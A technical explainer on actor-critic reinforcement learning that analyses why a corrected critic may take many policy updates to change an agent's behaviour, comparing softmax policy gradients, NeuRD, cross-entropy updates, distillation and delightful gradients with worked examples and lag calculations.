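# Why a corrected critic may not correct the policy: obsolete means in actor-critic and distilled agents

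## How a corrected value reaches behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Many agents have a critic, which estimates future reward, and a separately learned policy (also called the actor), which chooses the actions. When the world changes, the critic's estimates can change quickly while the policy keeps choosing the same actions.

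Take an agent in a room with a key and a locked box. Opening the box gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. Each run of the task, called an episode, starts from the same position and ends when the agent tries the box. The agent can fetch the key first, or it can go straight to the box, find it locked and get nothing. After enough episodes it fetches the key nearly every time. Then someone leaves the box unlocked. Going straight there now brings the same reward sooner, and fetching the key has become an obsolete means, a subgoal that no longer serves the end for which the agent learned it.

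Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advise designers to reward only the real goal, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might take them even when this loses the game. The designer of the key room followed that advice and never rewarded the agent for holding the key. If the agent keeps fetching the key anyway, the cause is not the reward itself but something between the reward and the action.

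### Reward, return and value

The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later is worth nine tenths as much. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from then on. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and only then follows its policy. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than what the policy gets on average in that state.

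Suppose that fetching the key takes one step, that opening the box takes one more, and that training has left the agent fetching the key 99 times in 100. The values at the start position are then:

| | Box locked | Box unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Q(fetch key) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q(go straight to box) | 0 | 1 |
| V(start) | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| Advantage of fetching the key | +0.009 | −0.001 |
| Advantage of going straight | −0.891 | +0.099 |

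A critic is refreshed once its estimates have moved from the left column to the right. The value of fetching the key has not fallen, because the key still leads to the reward on schedule. An agent that always fetches the key therefore never gets a worse outcome than it predicted, which might have lowered that value.

### Acting on values and acting on a stored policy

Some agents have no policy apart from their values. They look up Q for every available action and take the action with the highest value, perhaps with an occasional random action to explore. Correcting the values therefore corrects the agent's actions directly. In the episode after Q(go straight) passes 0.9, the agent goes straight to the box. The switch is abrupt, and as Sutton and Barto point out, an arbitrarily small change in the estimates can cause it if it gives a different action the highest value.

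An actor-critic agent works differently. Its policy has parameters of its own, usually written θ, and it can select an action without looking at any value. In the usual design for a short list of actions, the parameters produce a score for each action, called a preference or logit and written h(a) here. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp h(a) / Σ exp h(b), where the sum runs over all the actions b.

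Only the gaps between scores affect the action probabilities. A policy that fetches the key 99 times in 100 has a gap of ln 99, about 4.6, between its two scores.

These scores are preferences, not values. Q(fetch key) settles at 0.9 and stays there however long training lasts. But Sutton and Barto explain that if one action is best, learning keeps raising its preference further above the others, as far as the parameterisation allows. The two corrections therefore differ in size, because the critic has to move one estimate from 0 to 1, while the policy has to close a gap whose width depends on how long the old arrangement lasted.

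An instrumental habit is an action that the policy learned to take because it once led to reward, and that it now takes regardless of that reward. Fetching the key from an unlocked room is an example. The word "habit" comes from psychology, where it describes much the same thing in animals.

There are good reasons to store a policy separately even when the agent already has the values. A stored policy can mix actions in exact proportions, as a poker player must when bluffing. It can also handle continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, where comparing Q for every option is impractical. And its probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change, which gives policy-gradient methods stronger convergence guarantees than methods that pick the highest value. But this smoothness also prevents the agent from switching suddenly to the unlocked box.

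### The update that joins critic to policy

What connects the two parts is the policy gradient. In words: change the parameters so as to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. For a single state, with every action taken into account, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the update as

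θ ← θ + η Σₐ ∇π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − V(s)]

where η is the step size and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely. Subtracting V(s) leaves the sum unchanged. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and anything that is the same for all the actions cancels out. The policy moves only on differences between actions.

If each action simply has its own score, the formula reduces to the softmax policy gradient:

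h(a) ← h(a) + η π(a) [Q(a) − V]

Each score changes by the action's probability times its advantage. In the unlocked room, with a refreshed critic and η = 1, the score for going straight rises by 0.01 × 0.099, or about 0.001. The score for fetching the key falls by 0.99 × 0.001, the same amount. This update raises the probability of going straight to the box from 1 per cent to about 1.002 per cent, so the behaviour hardly changes even though the critic is entirely correct. Later updates are larger because the probability of going straight grows, but *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) proves that policy gradients are still slow to unlearn.

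Most agents cannot evaluate every action at every step. They learn from the action they happened to take, using the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s. The term r + γV(s′) is a second estimate of the value of s, made one step later, after observing the reward r, and δ is that estimate minus V(s). The critic's update moves V(s) a little toward the second estimate. The policy update also uses δ, making the action just taken more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If V is exact, the average δ over many tries of an action in s equals that action's advantage.

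This is also how the key became attractive. When the agent first opened the box with the key, all values were still zero and δ was 1, so the value of holding the key went up. In later episodes, picking up the key gave a positive δ without any reward, because it led to a state to which the critic now assigned a positive value.

After the box is unlocked, an agent that fetches the key still gets δ = 0.9 × 1 − 0.891 = 0.009. Only the rare episodes in which it skips the key give a different δ, which rises from −0.891 to +0.109.

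A critic that estimates only V, which is the usual choice, does not rank the two actions. Ranking them requires comparing r + γV(s′) for each, which means either trying both or having a model that predicts where each one leads.

### Where a correction can stall

A correction thus passes from the reward to the critic, then through a policy update to the parameters, and from there to behaviour. Laroche and Tachet des Combes use a notation that makes it easy to see where this can fail. They write a policy update as θ′ = U(θ, d, q, η), where the new parameters θ′ depend on the old parameters θ, the weight d given to each state (classically, how often the current policy visits it), the estimated action values q, and the step size η. Refreshing the critic changes only q, so the old parameters still contain everything the policy learned while the box was locked.

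First, q may still be wrong. To correct its estimates, an agent without a model of its environment has to visit a state, act there and experience what follows, possibly many times. If an agent in the key room goes straight to the box once in 100 episodes, and each try moves Q(go straight) a tenth of the remaining way to 1, the estimate takes 22 tries to pass 0.9. That is about 2,200 episodes if the policy does not change in the meantime. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q and explores equally rarely has the same problem, so acting directly on values does not protect against a stale critic. By contrast, a model-based agent plans using learned predictions of what its actions lead to. Once its model includes the unlocked box, planning can change its choice at the start without further practice.

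Even when the critic is right, the policy may get too little signal. The softmax update multiplies the advantage by the probability of the action, which is smallest for the actions the agent had stopped taking under the old policy. Hennes and colleagues identify this factor as the reason softmax policy gradients adapt poorly when an action that was once safe to ignore becomes valuable. The weighting by d similarly shrinks the update in states the agent seldom visits. The advantage may itself be small, as it is here, where the detour for the key takes away only a tenth of the reward.

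The policy may also no longer be in training. Developers commonly stop training at some point and deploy the agent with fixed parameters, which makes the step size effectively zero. A critic that kept learning after that could be perfectly accurate about the unlocked box without changing what the agent does.

### Why the actor usually learns more slowly

In much of actor-critic theory, the policy is deliberately updated more slowly than the critic. The critic estimates the current policy's value, which changes as the policy changes. If the policy changed too fast, the critic's estimates would always be out of date, and the policy would be updated in bad directions.

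The remedy is to update the critic faster than the actor. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) proposed actor-critic algorithms with two time scales, in which the critic uses temporal-difference learning and the actor follows an approximate gradient based on the critic's output. Konda and Tsitsiklis's *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* gives the conditions on the step sizes. Both must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sums are infinite (so that the parameters can travel any distance) but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite (so that noise dies out). The ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's, raised to some positive power, must also have a finite sum, which forces the ratio towards zero.

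A critic step of 1/k^0.6 and an actor step of 1/k at update k would satisfy these conditions. The critic's step is about 40 times the actor's at the ten-thousandth update and about 250 times at the millionth, so the policy is almost stationary relative to the critic. Observations from recent episodes also remain useful, since the policy that produced them is close to the present one.

This arrangement is awkward when a means becomes obsolete. The theory assumes that the task does not change, and it guarantees only that, with the more exact of the two critics that Konda and Tsitsiklis analyse, the gradient of the average cost comes arbitrarily close to zero in the long run. It does not guarantee how soon the policy recovers if the box is unlocked at update one million, when the actor's steps have become tiny. A small gradient also does not guarantee good behaviour. In the unlocked room, the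 gradient for each score is about 0.001, and the agent still fetches the key 99 times in 100.

The critic conventionally learns faster than the actor, but this order can be reversed. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) observes that a fast critic with a slow actor imitates policy iteration, the classical method of evaluating a policy and then improving it. A fast actor with a slow critic imitates value iteration, which updates the values as if the agent always took the best action, and the paper proves that this version also converges. In the reversed scheme, the policy should follow the current values closely, and the delay should come mainly from the critic instead.

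### Distillation, correction lag and the safeguard

Some policies have no link to a critic at all. Distillation means training one policy to copy the action choices of another policy or of a search. The standard way is to raise the probability of whatever the teacher did:

θ ← θ + η ∇ ln π(a_teacher|s)

This formula contains neither a reward nor Q. Laroche and Tachet des Combes mention an early use of it, in which researchers trained experts on different tasks and distilled their policies into a single agent. If the expert for the key room was trained while the box was locked, the copy fetches the key, and correcting the expert's critic afterwards does not change the copy. For the correction to reach the copy, it must first change the expert's choices, and then someone must retrain the copy on the new choices.

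Whether a corrected value changes the policy depends on where the labels come from and whether they are recomputed, not on the form of the loss. Laroche and Tachet des Combes also study an update that differs only in copying the action with the highest current Q. With that rule, a corrected value changes the target at the next update.

We can compare the delay across these different agents by measuring the correction lag, which is the number of policy updates between the moment the critic ranks the new means first and the moment the policy prefers it (gives it a higher probability than the old one). In the key room, the count begins when Q(go straight) exceeds Q(fetch key) and ends when the agent goes straight to the box more than half the time. The lag excludes the time the critic needed to correct its ranking, so it measures only the policy's delay. An agent that picks the highest Q has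 a lag of zero. For a policy that receives no further updates, the count never ends.

The lag matters most to anyone who relies on a revaluation safeguard, a procedure that periodically re-estimates the value of means so that an agent drops those that no longer serve their ends. The designer of the key room might add a routine that tries both options every thousand episodes and corrects their Q values. An agent that picks the option with the highest Q value will stop fetching the key in the next episode, but if the agent has a stored policy, the routine corrects only the critic, and the agent keeps fetching the key until enough policy updates have followed.

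## One choice with exact updates: counting the steps to unlearn

A short calculation gives the number of policy updates a correction needs in a bandit problem, which has only one state. The agent chooses between two actions, the old means and the new one, and the critic already has the right value for both. Each update takes both actions into account, whichever one the agent tries, so chance doesn't affect the result. Any remaining delay comes from the policy update itself.

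### The lag for two actions

Let p be the probability of the old means and Δ = Q(new) − Q(old) the value gap. The policy's average value V is Q(old) + (1−p)Δ, so the advantage of the old means is −(1−p)Δ and the advantage of the new means is pΔ. Under the softmax policy gradient, each update therefore lowers the old score by ηp(1−p)Δ and raises the new score by the same amount.

The gap between the two scores is x = ln(p/(1−p)), and each update shrinks it by 2ηp(1−p)Δ. The policy reaches parity, with both actions equally likely, when x = 0. When p is close to 1, p(1−p) is close to zero, so the gap hardly moves.

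Expressed through x, p(1−p) is 1/(2 + 2 cosh x), where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. If the steps are small enough to treat as a continuous flow, the number of updates to parity is

lag ≈ (1/ηΔ) ∫₀ˣ (1 + cosh u) du = (x + sinh x)/(ηΔ)

with sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. For a policy that strongly favours the old means, sinh x is much the larger term, and it is about half the odds p/(1−p). Ten times the odds therefore means about ten times the lag.

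Hennes and colleagues propose an algorithm called Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), which leaves out the probability factor:

h(a) ← h(a) + η [Q(a) − V]

The gap then shrinks by ηΔ at every update, however rare the new means has become, and the lag is x/(ηΔ). With η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the two formulas give these lags:

| Starting probability of the old means | Score gap x | Softmax policy gradient | Without the probability factor |
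|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 66 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 541 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5,064 | 69 |

These numbers are calculated rather than measured. Applying the softmax updates one at a time, without the continuous approximation, adds only a few updates to each. The key room matches the second row because, although its value gap is only 0.1, η = 1 makes the product ηΔ 0.1 again. The agent therefore needs about 541 updates before it goes straight to the box as often as it fetches the key.

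Most of that wait comes at the beginning. About 257 of the 541 updates raise the probability of the new means from 1 to 2 per cent, and only the last 66 raise it from 10 to 50 per cent. After 200 updates the agent still uses the old means more than 98 per cent of the time, so a designer who looked at its behaviour then might wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

Halving the value gap Δ doubles the lag but halves the reward lost with each mistake, so the total expected loss before parity does not depend on Δ. If the agent makes one choice per update, that loss is (x + eˣ − 1)/(2η). Starting from p = 0.99 with η = 0.1, the loss is about 513 units of reward, spread over 541 updates if the gap is 1 and over 5,409 if it is 0.1.

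### Unlearning takes as long as learning

The same formula gives the number of updates the policy took to acquire its preference. Starting from even odds, a policy needs (x + sinh x)/(ηΔ) updates to build a gap of x in favour of the better action. If the two actions' values then swap, it needs the same number to return to even odds.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove an exact version of this. They apply n updates with values of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, then swap the values and count the updates until the first action is no more likely than it was at the start. With a constant step size, policy gradients need more than n updates to do this. The proof covers the softmax and any other parameterisation in which, roughly, an action's probability responds less and less to its score as the probability approaches 1. It does not cover networks with more parameters than the policy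 needs.

The return takes even longer if the new values differ by less than the old ones did. While the box was locked, fetching the key was better by 0.9, and an agent that started from even odds would have reached a 99 per cent probability of fetching it in about 60 updates with η = 1. Unlocking the box reverses the ranking but leaves a gap of only 0.1, so returning to even odds takes nine times as many updates.

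Shrinking step sizes add to the delay because the step sizes on the way back must add up to the same total, and later steps contribute less to it. For a step size proportional to 1/√t at update t, Laroche and Tachet des Combes calculate that policy gradients need at least 3n − 4√n + 1 updates to return, or 2,875 for n = 1,000. For an actor step of 1/k, the schedule used earlier to illustrate the two-time-scale conditions, the same reasoning gives about 1.8 million updates for the same n.

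### A faster return and its price

Learning and unlearning need not be symmetric. The cross-entropy update of Laroche and Tachet des Combes, which copies the action with the highest current Q, unlearns much faster. It raises that action's score by η(1 − π(best)) and lowers each other action's score by η times its own probability. If the policy has settled on the wrong action, 1 − π(best) is close to 1, so the step is nearly η. The steps shrink as the policy comes to favour the right action. Learning therefore slows near the end, as with policy gradients, but unlearning starts fast.

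After n updates one way, this update needs at most 2 + (1/η) ln(1 + 2ηn) to return. Another method, direct parameterisation, stores the action probabilities themselves and, whenever an update pushes them outside the range from 0 to 1, moves them back to the nearest valid values. It needs at most 1/η updates, rounded up. For n = 1,000, η = 0.1 and a start from even odds, the comparison is:

| Update | Probability of the old means after 1,000 updates | Updates needed to return |
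|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | 0.995 | more than 1,000 |
| Without the probability factor | 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.995 | at most 55 |
| Direct parameterisation | 1 | 10 |

The softmax and cross-entropy policies learn to choose the old means with almost the same probability, so they differ only in how many steps they take to unlearn that choice. The cross-entropy bound is also loose, since the continuous approximation puts the actual number at a little over 30.

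In the earlier table, dropping the probability factor helps a great deal when the policy starts at a given probability, such as 0.999. In the second row here, the policy trains without the factor from the start, so it never slows down as it learns. Its score gap grows by 0.1 per update without limit, reaches 100 after 1,000 updates, and takes another 1,000 to close. NeuRD is therefore a good way to correct a policy trained by another method, but a policy trained with NeuRD takes as many updates to unlearn a choice as it took to learn it, as with the softmax policy gradient.

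Hennes and colleagues skip any change to a score that would take it outside the range from −β to β. They introduced this rule to avoid numerical problems, but it also limits the lag. The gap can never exceed 2β, so the lag can never exceed 2β/(ηΔ). With β = 3, the policy can still choose the old means 99.75 per cent of the time, but the lag is at most 60 updates, however long the policy trained.

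The cross-entropy update also has drawbacks. The first is that it can make the policy worse. In an example by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, three actions have scores of 10, 0 and 0 and values of 0.99, 1 and 0. The policy almost always takes the first action. One update with η = 1 lowers the first score to about 9 and raises the second to about 1. Because the first score has fallen, the probability of the third action also rises, from 0.0045 to 0.0123 per cent. The resulting loss outweighs the gain from taking the second action more often, and the policy's average value drops from 0.98996 to 0.98988.

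The loss is tiny, but it removes the guarantee of steady improvement that a convergence proof would need. A modified version, which lowers all the other scores equally, restores the guarantee and keeps the same bound on the return.

Both versions also work poorly with sampled outcomes, because they use only the ranking of the actions, not the size of the gap. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The second averages 2, but it looks worse in four samples out of five, so an update that copies the apparent winner will mostly favour the first. A policy gradient avoids this error because the occasional reward of 10 produces a correspondingly large step.

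The cross-entropy updates were the slowest that Laroche and Tachet des Combes tested on randomly generated 100-state problems where actions had random outcomes. They improved considerably when half of the policy's updates used experience from a separate exploring agent, which let the critic correct its bad estimates sooner. Direct parameterisation tolerates sampling, but as of 2022 nobody had found a way to apply its correction step to neural networks.

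### A useless third action

Adding an action that no sensible agent would use can make the softmax policy gradient slower to unlearn. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Its opponent follows a fixed plan, playing heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. After each round, the learner sees the reward each action would have earned.

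The measure is regret, the total the best single action would have earned minus the total the learner earned. Over T rounds, always playing tails earns 0.2T. Hennes and colleagues compared the softmax policy gradient with Hedge, an older algorithm that applies a softmax to the actions' total past payoffs. In a bandit, Hedge and NeuRD are the same algorithm.

With two actions, the regret of the softmax policy gradient grew roughly as √T, even with the best step size for each game length T. Adding a third action, which forfeits the round and always pays −1, made the regret grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round did not shrink in longer games. Hedge's regret stayed constant.

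Hennes and colleagues attribute the delay to the probability factor, which keeps the score of tails from rising quickly after the switch. The score of heads also falls slowly, because the advantage of heads is close to zero. Heads now has a payoff of −1, and the learner plays heads so often that its average payoff is also close to −1.

A rough calculation shows how the forfeit lengthens unlearning. Let q be the small probability of tails late in the first phase. Forfeiting has the same low payoff as tails, so its probability is also q. It lowers the average payoff, which increases the advantage of heads, and the lead of heads over tails grows by about 6ηq per update instead of 4ηq. After the switch, forfeiting has the same payoff as heads, so it does not speed up the reversal, and the lead shrinks by only about 4ηq per update. Unlearning therefore takes about one and a half times as long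 as learning. Learning took 40 per cent of the game, so unlearning takes about 60 per cent, and the learner starts to prefer tails at about the moment the game ends.

A learner can have low regret and still be slow to correct. With two actions, the softmax learner keeps playing heads for about as long after the switch as before it, but its earlier wins offset the losses. Hedge does the same, because its totals for heads and tails take another 0.4T rounds to become equal. The forfeit lengthens the softmax learner's delay from about 40 to about 60 per cent of the game and leaves Hedge's at 40. This difference is real, but much smaller than one would expect from the contrast between linear and constant regret.

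*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) describes a related weakness in methods that average over the past. The experiment used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs changed every 3,000 steps. Hedge and a time-averaged form of the replicator dynamics, the evolutionary game theory model that NeuRD builds on, both slowed markedly after each change. Values accumulated before the change biased the average, and the bias shrank to a third of its size only after twice as many steps as had come before the change.

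The advantage of NeuRD over the softmax policy gradient extends beyond bandits. Hennes and colleagues tested both on three small card games (Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel), with neural networks as policies. They reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations without resetting the policies. In all three games, NeuRD converged faster and ended closer to equilibrium, the point at which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both methods included a bonus for keeping the policies random, which limits how far the scores can drift apart.

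Removing the probability factor makes updates much noisier when the agent learns only from the actions it samples. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that a sampled update has to divide by the probability of the action taken, to make up for how seldom rare actions appear in the data. The probability factor in the softmax policy gradient cancels this division, but NeuRD lacks that factor, so the update for an action tried once in a thousand times is multiplied by a thousand.

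Morrill and colleagues propose a compromise that adds a constant to the divisor and caps the result at 1. On a ball-catching task, the compromise did best with the constant at its maximum, where it is most similar to the softmax policy gradient, and it performed nearly as well as that method. On a pole-balancing task, it did substantially worse than the softmax policy gradient at every setting. Neither task changed during training, and both used the step sizes that suited the softmax policy gradient best, so these results show the harm from dropping the factor but do not test the benefit.

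### Settling on the second-best action

If a third action is nearly as good as the best one, the probability of the old means may fall quickly while the third action becomes the most probable. The count of updates then has to continue until the best action is more probable than every alternative, not just the old means.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with respective probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so it nearly always takes the worst action. With exact updates and a step size of 0.4, it needs more than 7,000 updates to reach the best one. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to the best action after 100 updates.

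At the first update, the slow policy's average reward is 0.149, which gives the best action an advantage of 0.851 and the second-best an advantage of 0.751. But the second-best action is five times as likely, so its score rises more than four times as fast. As a result, the policy soon leaves the worst action and moves to the second-best. Researchers call a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one inferior action a suboptimal corner, because it lies at a corner on a diagram of all possible policies.

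Once the policy mostly chooses the second-best action, the two-action formula applies approximately. The value gap is now only 0.1, and a lag of 7,000 updates at a step size of 0.4 corresponds to odds of about 550 to 1 against the best action. The odds between the second-best and the best action were only 5 to 1 at the start, so the shift toward the second-best action has made the best action harder to learn.

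The worst action continues to matter even when the policy seldom takes it, because it holds the average reward below 0.9 and so gives the second-best action a positive advantage. Suppose the probabilities are 0.004, 0.988 and 0.008. The average reward is 0.894, and the advantage of the second-best action is only 0.006, against 0.106 for the best. After multiplication by the probabilities, however, the second-best action's score rises 14 times as fast. Near the corner, the best action's score starts to rise faster than the second-best's only when the best action is at least four times as likely as the worst. In general, the threshold for that ratio is

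(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three rewards in descending order. The closer the two good actions are in reward, the higher this threshold.

Mei and colleagues nevertheless prove that the softmax policy gradient always reaches the best action eventually. With a step size of 0.4, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability at any time. But if c is 0.002, the bound is 250,000/t. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1 anyway, and the bound is uninformative for the first 250,000 updates.

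An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices, can help. Mei and colleagues show that it makes long-run convergence much faster, with the error shrinking exponentially instead of in proportion to 1/t. It also limits how strongly a preference can build up. With two actions and a bonus of weight τ, the score gap settles at Δ/τ instead of growing indefinitely. However, the bonus permanently biases the policy. With τ = 0.1 and the three rewards above, the policy settles at about 73 per cent for the best action and 27 per cent for the second-best.

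A poor starting point is not the only cause of very slow convergence. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task with many states and at most three actions in each. The policy starts with equal probabilities everywhere and receives exact updates. Even so, the number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

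(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1−γ), which measures roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Much of this comes from states that have to wait for one another, and Li and colleagues designed the task to be as hard as possible, so it says little about typical tasks. It does rule out any general promise that exact values and an unbiased start will bring a timely correction.

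For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a bound for the natural policy gradient that does not depend on the number of states. The natural policy gradient rescales each update according to its effect on the action probabilities. Hennes and colleagues prove that NeuRD does this in part, applying the natural gradient to the softmax and the ordinary gradient to the rest of the network.

### Delightful policy gradients

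Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, tackle the trap at the corner without giving up the softmax. They study an update called Delightful Policy Gradient, which weights each action's contribution according to its advantage and its surprisal, −ln π(a), a number that is large for rare actions. The product of the two is the action's "delight", and an S-shaped function turns it into a weight between 0 and 1:

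w(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−delight(a)))

This version uses a temperature of 1. A lower temperature sharpens the distinction, and in the limit of zero the update ignores every action with a negative advantage.

In the example with probabilities of 0.004, 0.988 and 0.008, the rare best action gets a weight of 0.64 and the rare worst action gets 0.02. The second-best action gets 0.5 because it is neither rare nor much better than average. With these weights, the best action's score rises and the second-best action's falls slightly. The ordinary update raised the second-best action's score 14 times as fast as the best action's.

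Mei and Osband return to the start with action probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The softmax policy gradient needs over 7,000 updates to escape from there, and they find that the delightful version escapes much faster. In a second test, they vary the gap between the two best actions from 0.5 down to 0.01. As the gap narrows, the ordinary update's escape time grows faster than 1/gap, while the delightful update's escape time stays close to proportional to 1/gap.

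They also prove a bound for the zero-temperature version. Suppose there are K actions, the policy starts near the corner of an inferior action j, and the best action has at least a Kth of the remaining probability. Then the time until the best action catches up with j, or the policy leaves the neighbourhood of the corner, is at most

(4K / (Δε₀)) ln(π₀(j)/π₀(best))

where Δ is the gap in reward between the two actions, π₀ is the starting policy and ε₀ = 1 − π₀(j) is the probability that it leaves for all the other actions. Dividing this time by the step size gives the approximate number of updates.

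Mei and Osband describe the bound as logarithmic because the ratio between the two probabilities appears only inside a logarithm. The bound also has ε₀ in its denominator, so it is more than ten times as large for a policy that starts ten times closer to the corner.

With only two actions, the update does not help, because there is no third action to hold the policy in the corner and weights below 1 can only slow the policy's change. For a policy that uses the old means 99 per cent of the time, with η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the zero-temperature version needs about 576 updates to reach parity, compared with 541 for the ordinary softmax policy gradient. Delightful gradients thus remove the extra delay caused by inferior actions, but not the basic delay caused by the rarity of the new means.

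All these proofs assume that the policy has separate scores for every state. A neural network shares parameters across many states, and Mei and Osband show with a small counterexample that the method can then fail permanently. Two states are equally likely, and a single parameter sets the probability p of taking an action in both. The action gives a reward of 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, while not taking it gives 0. The best available policy is never to take the action, and the ordinary policy gradient learns this.

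The zero-temperature version leaves out the −100 because its advantage is negative. The update then depends only on the gain from acting in the first state and the gain from declining in the second. The second gain shrinks along with p, because declining is hardly better than average once the policy nearly always declines. The two gains balance at p = 1/11, and the policy stays there, losing about 4.1 per episode on average. At a temperature of 1, p settles near 0.116, which is slightly worse.

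A test with a real network gave a better result. Mei and Osband trained an image classifier to give the same wrong digit for every handwritten numeral, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then trained it for another 10,000 steps with a reward for each correct answer. The final error rate rose steadily with the length of the wrong training under the ordinary policy gradient, but stayed flat under the delightful version.

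## Sampled actions: when the alternative is almost never tried

Without exact updates, an agent whose critic estimates only V(s) learns about a nearly abandoned action only when it takes that action, which it rarely does.

Suppose an agent faces the same choice repeatedly. The old means gives a reward of 1 and the alternative gives 0.5, and the policy has learned to use the old means 99 per cent of the time. Then the reward for the old means drops to 0. No later state follows the choice, so the error is δ = r − V. A stale critic still has V at about 1, while a refreshed critic has V = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

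The sampled version of the softmax policy gradient changes the score of the action just taken by ηδ(1 − π(a)). With only two actions, the other score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With η = 0.1, the gap between the scores, which starts at about 4.6 in favour of the old means, changes as follows:

| | Stale critic (V = 1) | Refreshed critic (V = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Error after using the old means | −1 | −0.005 |
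| Error after trying the alternative | −0.5 | +0.495 |
| Change in the gap per use of the old means | −0.002 | −0.00001 |
| Change in the gap per try of the alternative | +0.099 | −0.098 |
| Total for 99 uses and one try | −0.099 | −0.099 |

The total change in the gap is the same with either critic, but it comes from different trials. With the stale critic, the 99 disappointing uses of the old means lower the gap by 0.198. The single try of the alternative then raises it by half that amount, because its reward of 0.5 is also below the critic's estimate of 1. With the refreshed critic, 99 per cent of the change comes from the single try of the alternative.

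### Why the average does not change

V(s) acts here as a baseline, a number that the update subtracts from the reward. Subtracting a baseline b changes the expected update by −b times

Σₐ π(a) ∇ ln π(a) = Σₐ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The same cancellation occurs in the exact update. It is known as baseline invariance and holds for any b that does not depend on the action taken, however wrong b is. A stale V(s) therefore does not bias the policy update, and refreshing it does not speed up the update on average. The exact-update formula gives a lag of about 1,082 updates with either critic.

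Baseline invariance does not apply to the next state's value, V(s′), because in a task with several steps V(s′) is part of the action's estimated outcome. If V(s′) is stale for the state that one action leads to, the estimate for that action is too high or too low, and refreshing the critic removes this bias.

### What the refresh takes away

A single run can differ a good deal from the average. An agent that takes the alternative 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of never taking it in 100 trials. In such a run, the stale critic still lowers the gap by about 0.2, but the refreshed critic lowers it by only 0.001. If the alternative never comes up, the policy would need about 513 uses of the old means to reach even odds with V fixed at 1, and about 51,000 with a critic that always has the exact V. Refreshing the critic first can therefore remove the shortfall between expected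 and actual reward that would have moved the policy away from the old means.

The size of this loss depends on how long the stale estimate would have lasted anyway, because a critic that is still learning also corrects itself. Suppose it moves V a fraction β of the way toward each new reward. After the old means stops producing reward, the errors are −1, −(1−β), −(1−β)² and so on, which add up to −1/β. With β = 0.1 the total is −10, enough to raise the probability of the alternative from 1 to about 1.02 per cent. Reaching even odds through these errors alone takes a total of −513, so the actor's step size would have to be more than 51 times the critic's. In conventional agents, the critic learns faster than the actor. It corrects nearly all of the error within a few dozen trials, so these agents lose little from a safeguard that refreshes V sooner.

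Whether the stale estimate is too high or too low also matters. In the key room, the alternative got better, so the stale V is too low. Each fetch of the key therefore produces a small positive error, which slightly strengthens the obsolete means. Refreshing the critic makes that error negative, so fetching the key no longer strengthens the obsolete means.

### Baselines and commitment

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that baselines, usually valued for making updates less noisy, also affect how readily a policy commits to an action. The paper compares pairs of baselines that produce equally noisy updates, one above and one below the baseline with the least noise. Most rewards exceed a low baseline, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat almost any action it takes, whereas a high baseline makes it less likely to repeat most actions and so makes it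 "second-guess itself".

After a loss, a stale critic is a high baseline of this kind. Noise does not explain the difference in the example above either, because the change in the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.01 per trial with both critics.

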